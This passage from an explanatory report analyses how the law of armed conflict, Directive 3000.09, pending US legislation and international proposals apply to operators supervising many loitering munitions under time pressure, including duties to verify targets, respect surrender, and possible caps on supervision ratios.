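Checks after a strike also matter, because reviewers can't learn from mistakes they never see. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". After the Minab strike, two quick stages of damage assessment were complete within a week. The third and fullest stage, a study of all the relevant intelligence, had not begun by early July. One official told Cohen that the separate investigation was meant to replace it. But Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran.

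## What does the law require of an attacker who is short of time?

An attacker who is short of time must still do everything feasible to check a target, but urgency reduces what is feasible. The law sets no minimum time for this check. The hardest question is whether an army can justify a less thorough check by a shortage of time that it created, by giving one operator too many munitions or ordering too many strikes.

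### The attacker's duties

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The table summarises the relevant articles from the ICRC's *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010) and applies them to the roadside example of a man beside a burnt-out truck and two figures carrying long objects.

| Article | Duty | At the roadside |
|---|---|---|
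| 48 | Distinguish civilians from combatants at all times | Work out whether the two figures are fighters |
| 50 | In case of doubt, treat a person as a civilian | Hold fire if the long objects could as easily be tools |
| 41 | Do not attack anyone who is surrendering, captured or disabled by wounds | Spare the man if he can no longer fight |
| 57(2)(a) | Do everything feasible to verify the target before attacking | Zoom in, change the angle or call a nearby unit |
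| 57(2)(b) | Cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out to be unlawful | Turn the munition away if the figures prove to be farmers |

Besides checking whether a target is civilian, attackers must verify under Article 57 that no other part of the Protocol forbids the attack, which includes checking whether the person has surrendered or is wounded. They must also check the surroundings, because they may not attack if they expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage.

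Article 41 protects a fighter whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances "should" recognise, as out of the fight. An operator who never looked at the fighter's hands therefore can't rely simply on not having seen them raised.

Article 51 forbids bombardment that treats clearly separated military targets in a town or village as a single target, so an army must judge each one separately.

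### States outside the treaty

By 2023 the Protocol had 174 member states, not including the United States and Israel. Customary law, the practices that states follow because they consider them legally binding, still applies to both countries. According to the ICRC's legal casebook, customary rules on the conduct of hostilities exist alongside the Protocol and cover civil wars as well as wars between states.

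*Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (Quéguiner, 2006) describes the duty to verify targets as codifying existing law. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) considers this duty likely to be customary law. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual also includes the duties to distinguish and to take feasible precautions. The United States is a party to the Hague Regulations of 1907, which forbid killing an enemy who has surrendered.

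The United States differed mainly on what to do when a target's status is in doubt. The 2015 edition of the manual said that customary law contains no presumption of civilian status. It argued that such a presumption could demand more certainty than war allows and encourage defenders to mix with civilians. The Pentagon reversed this position in July 2023. Caroline Krass, then its general counsel, explained in *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (Articles of War, 2023) that attackers must presume people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

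The new American wording may be stricter than the Protocol in one respect. Article 50 applies only when there is doubt, and Britain interprets it as requiring substantial doubt. The commentary *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (Articles of War, 2023) cites Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts's argument that American soldiers would have to start by treating everything around them as civilian. The practical difference may be small, because the manual still allows an attack despite some doubt if the attacker acts in good faith and takes feasible precautions. It doesn't allow attacks based on speculation.

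The presumption means that an overloaded operator should refuse requests to attack by default. Before opening a request, the operator knows only that software has marked somebody, so the munition should not attack unless that mark is good evidence by itself. Management by exception reverses this default, because the munition attacks unless the operator intervenes.

### What counts as feasible?

A precaution is feasible if it is practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military. When Britain signed the Protocol, the British definition of "feasible" specifically mentioned only circumstances relevant to military success. This seemed to let armies put their military interests first, and Britain added humanitarian considerations when it ratified the Protocol.

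The time available is one of these circumstances. The American manual lists it alongside the risks to civilians and friendly troops, and gives contact with the enemy as an example of a situation that may limit precautions. In *Fighting at Machine Speed* (Articles of War, 2026), Captain Megan Ezekannagha, an artillery officer, applies the manual to counterfire, the shelling of enemy guns. Ezekannagha finds no minimum standard in the law beyond feasibility. A crew shooting back at guns that have just fired may act on incomplete information, as long as it acts in good faith. Staff who plan an attack on the same guns in advance can check more, so the law requires more of them.

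A 20-second check can therefore be lawful in one case and unlawful in another. It might be enough when the target is a rocket launcher firing at a town. It is much harder to defend when the target is a name on a list that staff could have spent days checking, as with the people Lavender marked in Gaza.

Attackers must take practical steps to protect civilians even when they have little time. They can use criteria set in advance to quickly judge what Quéguiner calls "emerging targets", which appear suddenly and have to be struck within a very short time. Quéguiner cites evidence from the 2003 Iraq war that American estimates of civilian harm usually worked rather well for planned targets, but that staff had no time to make precise estimates for emerging ones.

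Under the reasonable-commander test, investigators consider what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time, not from what emerged later. The Kabul strike, for example, was not unlawful simply because the car turned out to be harmless. But Ezekannagha argues that good faith also requires attackers to consider relevant information they can reach and use, so a commander can't ignore a report they already have.

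This test is awkward to apply to an operator with eight video feeds, because all eight are available on the screen but nobody can take them all in at once. A fairer test would judge the operator by what a reasonable person could notice with that workload, and judge separately whether a reasonable commander would have assigned it.

According to Wolf, a precaution is feasible if its humanitarian benefit, mainly the number of civilians it spares, outweighs its military disadvantage. Giving operators longer for each review is a military disadvantage because the same number of people can then review fewer targets.

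The benefit of a precaution depends on how often the army makes mistakes. If 20 of every 100 people that software proposes as targets are civilians, a precaution that halves the error rate spares ten of them. If only one in 100 is a civilian, the same precaution spares one person per 200 proposals. An army that doesn't know its error rate can't estimate this benefit, so Wolf lists measuring that rate as the first possible precaution when choosing how software will classify people.

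### Time pressure that the attacker created

Suppose a commander assigns one operator to supervise eight munitions. The operator approves a strike on a wounded man after looking at him for five seconds, because seven other requests are waiting. The operator had no more time, but the commander could have assigned more operators. The Protocol has no specific rule on time pressure that attackers create for themselves, so both sides of this dispute have to argue from general duties.

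One view is that feasibility depends on the situation the attacker actually faced. The definition refers to the circumstances at the time, when seven requests were waiting. States have no legal duty to buy the most precise weapons or the most advanced reconnaissance equipment, even if they can afford them. By the same reasoning, they have no duty to train a particular number of operators, and a court that ruled on staffing would be judging an army's budget. A high ratio may also reflect a shortage of operators, since Ukraine can't assign four pilots to every raid if it doesn't have them.

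The opposing view is that planners must choose means and staffing that allow verification. Article 57 applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack" and covers their choice of means and methods. According to Quéguiner, the article's general duty of constant care covers whole military operations, including movements before any fighting starts, so it can apply before anyone has a target to verify.

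Wolf argues that the duty to verify extends to every stage at which an attacker could reduce the chance of a mistake. In one of Wolf's examples, an army carefully establishes that a factory is a military target, then orders pilots to attack from a great height for their own safety. The order leaves the pilots unable to tell the factory from similar civilian ones. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for a war crimes prosecutor said that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating information about targets, and direct their forces to use the available technical means to identify targets.

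The view that planners have this duty fits the text better. It doesn't depend on hindsight, because the planner's decision is judged by the circumstances when it was made, such as how many operators were free that evening. A commander with only one operator could perhaps do no more than launch fewer munitions, but if three more were resting in the next room, the commander could have used them. A shortage still counts, but the commander has to show that it existed.

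The commentary in Articles of War supports this conclusion with an argument about bias. The American manual treats training and other measures against cognitive bias as good policy that the law doesn't require. The commentary argues instead that if an army knows a bias leads to misidentified targets, and knows that a measure reduces it, using that measure is part of the duty to take feasible precautions. The same argument applies to supervision ratios, because an army whose own tests show more mistakes with eight feeds than with four knows about the danger and one way to reduce it.

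Lack of time is also a weaker excuse after repeated failures. Quéguiner argues that an attacker whose precautions have led to civilian losses in a number of cases must adjust them. A commander may have been unable to foresee the first overload, but should expect more after many have occurred.

Recent legal work on tempo has focused on headquarters rather than on operators with several munitions, but it raises the same concern. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) warns that the pace of American strikes on Iran risked overwhelming the practical capacity to verify targets and take precautions. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that civilian protection may gradually weaken as states accept less human judgement. If feasibility depended only on the operator's position, an army could weaken that protection just by speeding up, because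 the law would require fewer checks as the time for them shrank.

### Eight requests at once

If eight munitions request approval at the same moment and each request takes 60 seconds to review, a single operator needs eight minutes to answer them all.

In the first case, a platoon with one operator comes under unexpected mortar fire. Three of the operator's feeds show crews firing mortars. The operator can recognise each crew from the flashes in perhaps 15 seconds, and approves all three strikes within 45 seconds. This is much less checking than a planned attack would require, but it is probably all that is feasible while shells are landing on the platoon.

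The other five feeds show people who aren't firing, including a man lying beside a truck. The danger from the mortars doesn't make those five requests urgent, and the munitions assigned to them can keep circling. If the operator approved all eight strikes with one click, those five would be based on speculation. If one of the five feeds might show a fourth mortar crew, the operator should open it next and could reasonably decide on that request faster than on the other four.

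Both views of feasibility lead to much the same conclusion here, because the enemy chose when to attack. Their conclusions would differ more if the army had expected an attack for days and still left one operator to supervise eight munitions.

In the second case, a commander plans a 3 a.m. raid on eight positions around a village and wants all the munitions to arrive together. The table shows how long the requests wait with different numbers of operators.

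| Operators | Average wait before review | Time until the last decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 210 s | 8 min |
| 2 | 90 s | 4 min |
| 4 | 30 s | 2 min |
| 8 | 0 s | 1 min |

If feasibility is judged by the situation as it stands, a lone operator who sees people starting to run may lawfully decide after a very short look. The commander's duty to plan leads to a different answer, because the commander helped create the shortage of time by choosing the hour, the number of munitions, their simultaneous arrival and the staffing.

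The commander might have a good reason not to spread out the arrivals, because people at the remaining positions would escape after the first explosion. But adding three operators cuts the time until the last decision from eight minutes to two without giving up surprise. If those operators are available, using them seems feasible.

If they aren't available that night, the commander could wait. Quéguiner treats the timing of an attack as part of the choice of methods, citing Allied bombers in the Second World War that hit factories in occupied countries when the workers were away. The commander could also limit the raid to an ammunition store and other targets that staff have already verified and are unlikely to change, and leave positions with people in them for another night.

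### Calling off an approved strike

Article 57 requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack, even after it has been approved, if it "becomes apparent" that the target is unlawful or that the civilian harm would be excessive. According to Quéguiner, this duty applies to everyone from the planner to the pilot, and orders don't excuse a soldier from it.

The duty can continue after launch. In 1999 a NATO pilot attacking a radar site in Yugoslavia noticed a church nearby after launching the weapon. The pilot steered it off the target, and it exploded harmlessly in some woods.

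An attacker can also gain time by suspending an attack. On 14 April 1999, after several attacks on what they believed was a military convoy, NATO planners began to doubt that it was one. They suspended the attacks for more than 20 minutes while a slower aircraft took a closer look. Its crew reported a mixture of military and civilian vehicles, and NATO called off all further attacks. Quéguiner approves of the pause but adds that the planners could still be liable, because they should have had doubts before the first attacks.

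An operator supervising eight munitions is in a much worse position than the pilot near the church. If a munition reaches its target 40 seconds after approval, and the operator immediately spends 60 seconds on another request, the strike is over before the operator looks back.

Article 57 doesn't specify to whom the mistake must become apparent. If only what the operator notices counts, an army could reduce its duty by keeping its operators busy. That would be hard to reconcile with the duty of constant care, and with the protection in Article 41 for people whom the attacker should recognise as out of the fight. Quéguiner argues that a tank driver who sees civilians sheltering under a target bridge can't carry on in "wilful blindness". An operator who has seen nothing is less to blame than that driver, but a commander who knows that nobody watches strikes once they are approved is in a similar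 position to the driver.

Watching every strike to the end takes a lot of time. Suppose each munition sends a request every ten minutes, the operator approves half of the requests, and the army replaces each munition it uses. With four munitions, the operator would spend 24 minutes of every hour on reviews and eight minutes watching approved strikes. With eight munitions, the same work would take 64 minutes an hour, which is impossible.

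The commander could assign a second person to watch approved strikes, with the authority to abort them. Or the interface could keep the approved munition's video in front of the operator and hold back new requests until impact. Neither measure helps if the munition can't abort or usually loses its radio link in the final dive. In that case, the last useful check comes before approval, so the operator should take longer over it.

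Quéguiner notes that when time has passed since the planning or the decision, attackers must update their information to make sure the target hasn't changed. An operator with a backlog therefore has a legal duty to check the live picture for requests that have waited.

### Surrendering to a drone

Soldiers can surrender to a drone. Article 41 protects anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, as long as they commit no hostile act and don't try to escape. The ICRC confirms that this protection applies whatever technology the attacker uses. Geneva Call's *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2026) lists attacks on people who have clearly surrendered among the typical violations involving unmanned systems.

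A drone can't search a prisoner or treat a wound, and the ICRC acknowledges that safe evacuation, detention and basic care may be difficult. When unusual combat conditions prevent captors from evacuating prisoners, Article 41 requires the captors to release them and take feasible precautions for their safety. A soldier standing under a drone may not count as a prisoner yet, but the rule shows that being unable to hold someone doesn't make it lawful to attack them.

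Signals of surrender can be hard to read from above. Raised arms are fairly clear if the camera shows them, but a man who puts down his rifle may be surrendering or may need both hands to climb a wall. Unless the drone can signal back, by loudspeaker or otherwise, a man trying to surrender can't tell whether anyone has understood him. He may then panic and run, and an attempt to escape removes his protection. A wounded man crawling away from a burning truck may be trying to escape capture or just the flames.

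An operator may also suspect that a person is only pretending to surrender. The Protocol forbids soldiers to betray an enemy's trust in this way, but some may do it anyway. A distant operator usually risks only the munition by waiting, whereas an infantry soldier ten metres away risks being shot. The operator therefore has less reason to fire early, unless friendly troops are close to the person.

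A high supervision ratio makes it more likely that nobody will see a surrender. A man might hold up his arms for ten seconds on one feed while the operator is studying another. Somebody should have recognised the surrender if "in the circumstances" refers to a reasonably staffed crew, but perhaps not if it refers to one person watching eight feeds. The arguments about self-created time pressure also apply here, and they support judging the staffing as well as the operator.

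*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) describes the common objection that autonomous weapons can't recognise the subtle cues of surrender or incapacity. An operator without time to look can't recognise them either, even though a person formally approves each strike.

An army that accepted this weakness as normal might also break Article 40, which forbids conducting hostilities on the basis that there will be no survivors. One missed surrender would not show a violation, but a commander who sent munitions against groups of people knowing that operators could never notice a surrender would come close to one.

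### Better equipment as a legal duty

States don't have to buy the best equipment, but Quéguiner argues that once a state owns precise weapons, the law requires it to use them whenever practically possible. Most legal writers at the time disagreed and left the choice to commanders. One objection was that such a duty would hold rich armies to a higher standard than poor ones. Quéguiner replies that what is feasible already depends on each side's means, and that excusing a capable army because its enemy is less well equipped would defeat the purpose of protecting civilians.

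This argument also applies to sensors. If only some of an army's munitions have high-resolution cameras, it should send those to the village and the others to the empty forest. This places little burden on the army and gives the operator a better chance of seeing a surrender.

Ezekannagha argues that a decision-support system can be a feasible precaution, because it gathers and sorts more information than people could in the time available. The law doesn't require an army to adopt any specific technology. But once an army has such a system, a commander who doesn't understand it or fails to use it may not be assessing the available information in good faith.

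If that is right, good software makes lack of time a weaker excuse. An operator who can now find earlier video of a target in five seconds, instead of three minutes, will usually have to look at it. The note about the Minab school never reached commanders, which suggests that linking databases could be as important a precaution as adding a new algorithm.

However, speed alone does not protect anyone. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* warns that using software to speed up parts of targeting may encourage people to rely on unverified output. Wolf points out that if a slower human method makes fewer mistakes than a fast automated one, choosing the slower method is a possible precaution. But the software may be more accurate, so an army needs the error rates of both methods to tell which one is the precaution.

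The operator must also be able to overrule the software. Ezekannagha argues that if people can't change the system's firing commands, the system is effectively making the legal judgement, even though a person formally authorises the attack. An override button helps little if the operator has only eight seconds for each request.

### Operator, commander and designer

When an overloaded operator kills a protected person by mistake, legal responsibility extends beyond the operator, who is the easiest to blame because the log records who approved the strike. The ICRC says that both drone operators and their chain of command are accountable. Quéguiner adds that intelligence services are responsible if they provide unreliable information, as are planners who make the wrong decision through incompetence, negligence or bad faith.

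A state is responsible for a negligent breach, but not for a mistake that its forces made despite taking all feasible precautions. An individual's criminal guilt is usually harder to establish because it depends on what that person knew or intended. A state could therefore be responsible for an unlawful strike even if no court would convict the operator or the commander.

Swarms make it harder to find the person who decided. The Lieber Institute's 2026 analysis of the war in Ukraine, by Burak Oktenli, describes three ways of organising a group of drones:

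- Each drone engages only when its own targeting threshold is met, and the system records explicit human confirmations. Investigators can trace responsibility fairly easily.
- The operation succeeds if enough drones reach their targets. Responsibility spreads across the whole group, and no single drone's conduct shows whether the attack was lawful.
- One drone leads and the others follow. Responsibility is concentrated in the person who set the leader's parameters, who needs to have understood what the followers would do.

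Engineers and commanders choose between these designs long before the drones take off. Oktenli argues that a commander can't later point to a human decision that the design never required. Article 36 requires states to carry out a legal review of new weapons, and he recommends that they use this review to identify where human judgement enters each mode of operation.

Reviewers should examine the supervision ratio at the same time. An operator may be able to use a munition lawfully in a village when supervising two of them, but not when supervising 20. A review that tested the munition with one operator for each would miss this problem.

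The designer's legal position is less clear. The commentary in Articles of War takes the provisional view that, for systems that respond to very fast threats, the duty of good faith applies to the people who develop, test and buy them as well as to commanders. But an engineer at a private company doesn't normally plan or decide on attacks. If an interface hides the video as soon as the operator approves a strike, the state that accepted the interface and the commander who knew about the flaw are easier to hold responsible than the engineer.

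Investigators need good records to sort out these responsibilities. Oktenli calls for tamper-evident logs showing what the sensors detected, the software's confidence level and when each step happened. These logs can't prove that the readings were right, since an enemy may have deceived the sensors, so armies also have to protect the quality of the data. The logs should also show how many munitions the operator was supervising, how many requests were waiting and whether anyone was watching at impact, so that investigators can check for overload. Otherwise they may find a hasty approval and miss the staffing decision that caused it.

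## Do any rules cap the ratio or set a minimum time?

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't limit how many munitions one operator may supervise or set a minimum time for reviewing a target. The published British, Chinese and Russian positions compared below don't either. An army may set such limits in classified manuals or unit orders, but outsiders can't check those.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

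In Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense requires weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The requirement covers both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, whose operators select each target or target group. The directive's glossary does not define "appropriate levels". In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, the American government explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because no single level of judgement suits every weapon and situation.

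The screens and controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, for example by showing which actions are theirs and which are the machine's. The system must also give clear feedback on its status, and operators must have clear procedures for turning functions on and off. A screen could meet all these requirements and still show the operator requests from eight munitions at once.

The armed services must certify that operators have the training to exercise appropriate judgement and follow the law of war. Commanders must use each weapon in a way that fits its testing, training and approval. This could limit the ratio indirectly. If a service tested a munition with one operator supervising four, a commander who assigned eight to one operator would arguably be breaking the directive, but only if the service had recorded the ratio it tested.

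The directive requires realistic testing against an enemy who adapts. A senior official also oversees minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but these cover the performance of the autonomy, not of the operator and software together. The directive's definition of "failure" is broader and includes human error and faulty interaction between people and machines, so a wrongful approval by an overloaded operator would count. Designers must make failures less likely and reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, but the directive gives no figure for what is acceptable.

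The only clause about time requires the weapon to complete an engagement within a timeframe and area that match what the commander and operator intended, or else stop or request more input from the operator. This could help with outdated approvals, because a munition that took too long to reach the man beside the truck would have to stop or request approval again. But any new request would join the same queue as all the others.

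Autonomous weapons generally need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. In the second review, the officials check that the interface and training have been shown to allow appropriate judgement. Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode don't need either approval. One autonomous munition could therefore get more scrutiny from the Pentagon's leaders than 20 semi-autonomous ones under a single hurried operator. Just Security notes that some weapons able to act autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because policy restricts how soldiers use them. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews when the military need is urgent.

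The directive applies only to weapon systems, so it probably excludes targeting software such as Maven. Headquarters staff who approve targets would therefore have even less protection from overload under this policy than the person who controls the munitions.

Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official says the directive maintains that a human operator has always been in the loop. But the directive also sets out how to get autonomous weapons approved. Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 revision, told reporters at the time that it did not prohibit any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023).

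### The update due in September

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update to the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to finish it and required a review every year after that. The update must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. The memorandum also requires military AI to be controllable, meaning people can monitor what a system does and correct it when necessary. It doesn't cover how many systems one person can monitor.

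Three months after the deadline, the Pentagon had apparently still not published a revised directive, though it may have finished one without releasing it. Other work on autonomous weapons has continued. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo dated 30 November sets deadlines for issuing guidance to the forces and choosing a commander. The new command is due to begin limited operations by 1 October 2027. If the Pentagon waits until then to settle supervision ratios, units will already have organised their crews around whatever the equipment allows.

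A week after Trump's order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected to the hurry in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego warned that weaker safeguards or rushed reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. Allied governments might then close bases or airspace to American forces, which would give an enemy a reason to trick hastily fielded weapons into causing such incidents. Gallego asked six questions, including whether the Pentagon group responsible for autonomous warfare had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm, but none was about how many weapons one operator would supervise.

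Horowitz is less worried about the revision. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to put reliability first, and that the current directive can adapt to new technology. He also sees an opportunity for Congress to write human judgement into law. The campaign group ARI's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) makes a stronger case for legislation, because the Pentagon can rewrite its directive at any time without a vote. A law would be harder to weaken, but if it copied the directive's undefined phrase, it would protect an overloaded operator no better.

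### What Congress proposed

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put a framework for autonomous weapons and military AI into its draft of the annual defence bill. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the framework would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and require that operators be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control in an emergency. The system would have to give operators enough monitoring data and keep records of how it selected targets. The draft would also write the existing senior review into law.

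Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft would essentially ban using AI or autonomous technology to apply lethal force without appropriate human judgement. Since this covers AI as well as autonomous weapons, it would probably apply when software proposes a target and an operator approves it. An operator who approved a strike every eight seconds might be breaking the rule, but a court or inspector would have no minimum time to compare with the log of approvals.

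The committee drew on a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026). Kelly's bill contains several measures that could help with supervision ratios:

- Systems would keep records of operators' actions as well as the software's, so that investigators could review an engagement afterwards.
- The Pentagon's testing office would publish benchmarks for how well people and machines perform together.
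- Operators could report inadequate interfaces without fear of punishment.
- A central database would collect failures and near misses, including cases where a system selected the wrong target but nobody attacked it.

The database could eventually supply the error rates that the laboratory studies lack if each entry included the number of munitions and waiting requests, and if the Pentagon also counted the decisions that went well. Without that count, nobody could tell whether ten near misses with eight munitions per operator came from 100 decisions or 100,000.

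Kelly would require certification by the testing office only for weapons that can select and engage targets without human supervision. An army might argue that a swarm is supervised if one person is watching it, however many drones it has. The design requirements also apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and some apply only when appropriate to the system's design.

Most of the Senate language came from another bill, by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. That bill (Office of Senator Coons, 2026) would have the Pentagon sort systems by the level of human judgement needed to reduce the risk to its own personnel and to civilians. The Pentagon could set a maximum ratio for each level, though the bill doesn't require one. A summary of the bill, *RAIDA One Pager* (2026), describes a manual override that would be required until AI systems were about as reliable as crewed ones.

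That standard depends heavily on whom the Pentagon compares the software with. A full Reaper crew watching one target would be hard to match. Software could pass much sooner against an operator who has eight feeds and a backlog, even if it made more mistakes than the full crew. The Pentagon would then have overloaded its operators and used their poor performance as a reason to remove the override.

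Two Democrats and a Republican in the House proposed a more specific check in July. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a bill that would require human oversight or approval whenever an AI-enabled weapon is meant to kill. For the first five years, commanders would also have to verify AI-generated targets with a source that doesn't use AI. This would take time but provide independent evidence. A recent photograph might have exposed an outdated record like the one for the Minab school, but an old map would not have.

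The House version of the defence bill leaves more to the Pentagon. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, this version would require guidelines for AI that recommends targets or engagements, which would fill the gap in the rules for software such as Maven.

The full Senate never voted on its committee's bill. An attempt to open debate failed by 50 votes to 46 on 14 July (LegiScan, *US SB4784*, 2026), and the House passed its own version eight days later. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text that drew on both bills. A requirement in either earlier version becomes law only if the negotiators kept it and the final bill is enacted.

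### Britain, China and Russia

Britain's 2022 defence AI policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". This involvement can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its operating limits in advance. One person could therefore set limits for 50 drones the night before and count as involved in all their attacks. The policy leaves officials to decide case by case what kind of control is right, much as the American directive does.

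In a paper submitted to the Geneva talks in 2022, China defined unacceptable autonomous weapons more narrowly, as ones that are lethal, work without human control throughout their task, can't be stopped, kill indiscriminately and can learn to behave in ways people didn't expect. If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, the ban wouldn't cover any weapon with an off switch. One operator could supervise 100 munitions with one off switch, even without time to look at a single target.

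Russia argues that existing law governs autonomous weapons. Jurist reports that an earlier Russian paper for the Geneva talks called for balancing humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Russia has also argued in the talks that each state should choose its own forms of human control, which would leave any supervision ratio to the army that uses it.

All these governments accept that humans have some role, but disagree about when humans must exercise it. Under China's paper, it would be enough that a human can stop the weapon, while under Britain's policy it may be enough that a human set the weapon's limits beforehand. Either condition can be met without anyone looking at the person the weapon is about to hit.

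### The Red Cross limits and the Geneva talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed the most concrete international limits. In 2021 it called on states to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users can't sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limiting the types of target and the duration, area and scale of use. It also proposed keeping them away from civilians and under effective human supervision, with time to intervene.

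These limits make it easier for the person who activates a weapon to foresee what it will hit. Someone who has just checked an empty field can predict fairly well what a munition will find there in the next ten minutes. If the munition searches a whole district for six hours, a convoy of refugees could arrive long after the check. A limit on scale could also control how many attacks follow from one human decision, and is the closest thing to a supervision cap in any of the international proposals. The Red Cross does not specify numbers for these limits.

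However, the proposal covers only autonomous weapons. It would not apply to an operator who selects every target for 20 munitions, even if each selection takes only a few seconds.

The UN expert group on autonomous weapons has been working on a draft since 2024, and the 2025 version calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It lists limits on targets, duration, area and scale among the ways to achieve this. Like the Red Cross, the group describes an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. Drafters could extend the text to weapons with overloaded operators by specifying that a click counts as intervention only if the operator had enough time and information to make a real choice. Otherwise, an army could avoid all the instrument's limits by adding an approve button.

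The group meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Many of those states hoped that a review conference in Geneva would order negotiations on a binding treaty, but it ended on 21 November 2026 without doing so. According to Jurist, decisions required consensus, and the United States and Russia were among the powers that opposed negotiations. The conference gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to work out an instrument and put off deciding whether the instrument would be legally binding.

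The United States preferred voluntary norms. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, and it called the outcome of the talks a diluted mandate. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called it a significant step forward. He has a point, because after more than ten years of talks, the group now has a mandate to produce an instrument. But the group will still need consensus when it finishes, so the states that blocked a treaty mandate this year can block a binding text in 2028.

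The table shows which rules and proposals would apply to a weapon whose operator selects every target.

| Rule or proposal | Status | Would it apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09: design, interface, training and testing | Latest published version, 2023 | Yes |
| Directive 3000.09: senior review | Latest published version, 2023 | No, unless the weapon also has an autonomous mode |
| Senate committee's framework | Committee draft, June 2026 | Probably, if AI proposes the targets |
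| House guidelines for AI that recommends targets | House draft, 2026 | Yes, through the software |
| House bill on human approval and non-AI checks | Introduced July 2026 | Yes, if the weapon is AI-enabled |
| Red Cross limits | Proposed in 2021 | No |
| Geneva instrument | Talks in 2027 and 2028 | Not as the 2025 draft describes these weapons |

### Capping the number of vehicles

The simplest new rule would be a fixed limit, such as four munitions per operator. Soldiers could understand it immediately, and control software could enforce it by blocking a fifth munition from connecting to the same login.

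The number of munitions is a poor measure of an operator's workload, because the request rate depends heavily on where they fly. A limit of four per operator would allow four munitions over a busy crossroads that together send 120 requests an hour, twice as many as the operator can review at a minute each. It would forbid ten munitions over a forest that together send five requests an hour. It would also stop a pilot in Lasar's Group from handling five bombers, even if they arrived one at a time.

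Armies could evade the limit by counting a whole swarm as one system. Auterion's formation in Florida might then count as a single vehicle, although it attacked three targets. Counting warheads would prevent this, but a commander could still list a second operator on duty and let the first do all the work. If the limit applied only to semi-autonomous weapons, an army could avoid it by switching to autonomous ones, which would remove the operator's decision.

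An army's own auditors could check compliance with the limit using duty lists and software logs. Checking would be much harder for other countries, because their inspectors can count the drones and control stations in a depot but can't tell from that how many drones one person will supervise in battle. A software update could also change that number quickly.

### Capping approvals per hour

A limit on approvals per hour would more closely reflect the time available for judgement. If reviews average 60 seconds, the 70 per cent rule allows 42 an hour. If each request shows five people and takes 100 seconds, the rule allows only 25. An army would therefore need different limits for different kinds of target, or would have to limit the number of people and objects an operator judges instead of the number of approvals.

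The limit would also have to count refusals. An operator who may approve only 20 strikes an hour could still receive 120 requests, and would have to hurry through all of them to find the 20. If refusals count, the operator has no reason to approve a doubtful strike to save time.

Even with an hourly total of 42 requests, all of them could arrive within ten minutes, leaving about 14 seconds for each. A limit of seven in any ten minutes would prevent this, although those seven could still arrive together. A minimum time for each review would have the same weakness as the delayed approve button.

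This limit would have stopped the Israeli officer who described spending 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked, a pace of 180 people an hour, but only if it covered intelligence staff. If it covered only weapon operators, an army could rush the review at headquarters and send the operator a short list of targets that already look approved.

Kelly's bill would require records of operators' actions, which could show whether an army kept to its limit. Investigators could compare when each video opened with when the operator made a decision, and spot anyone who had supposedly reviewed targets on two screens at once. The logs would have to be secure, because the unit that keeps them may also want more strikes. Rival states are unlikely to share such logs with each other, because the logs would reveal how their armies fight.

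Somebody must also decide what happens to the forty-third request in an hour. The munition could keep circling, or another operator could take the request, but a platoon under mortar fire can't wait for the next hour, so the rule would need an exception for such attacks. Commanders could abuse the exception by calling every target urgent, so they should have to record the threat each time, and someone outside the unit should check how often they use the exception.

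### Testing at the intended workload

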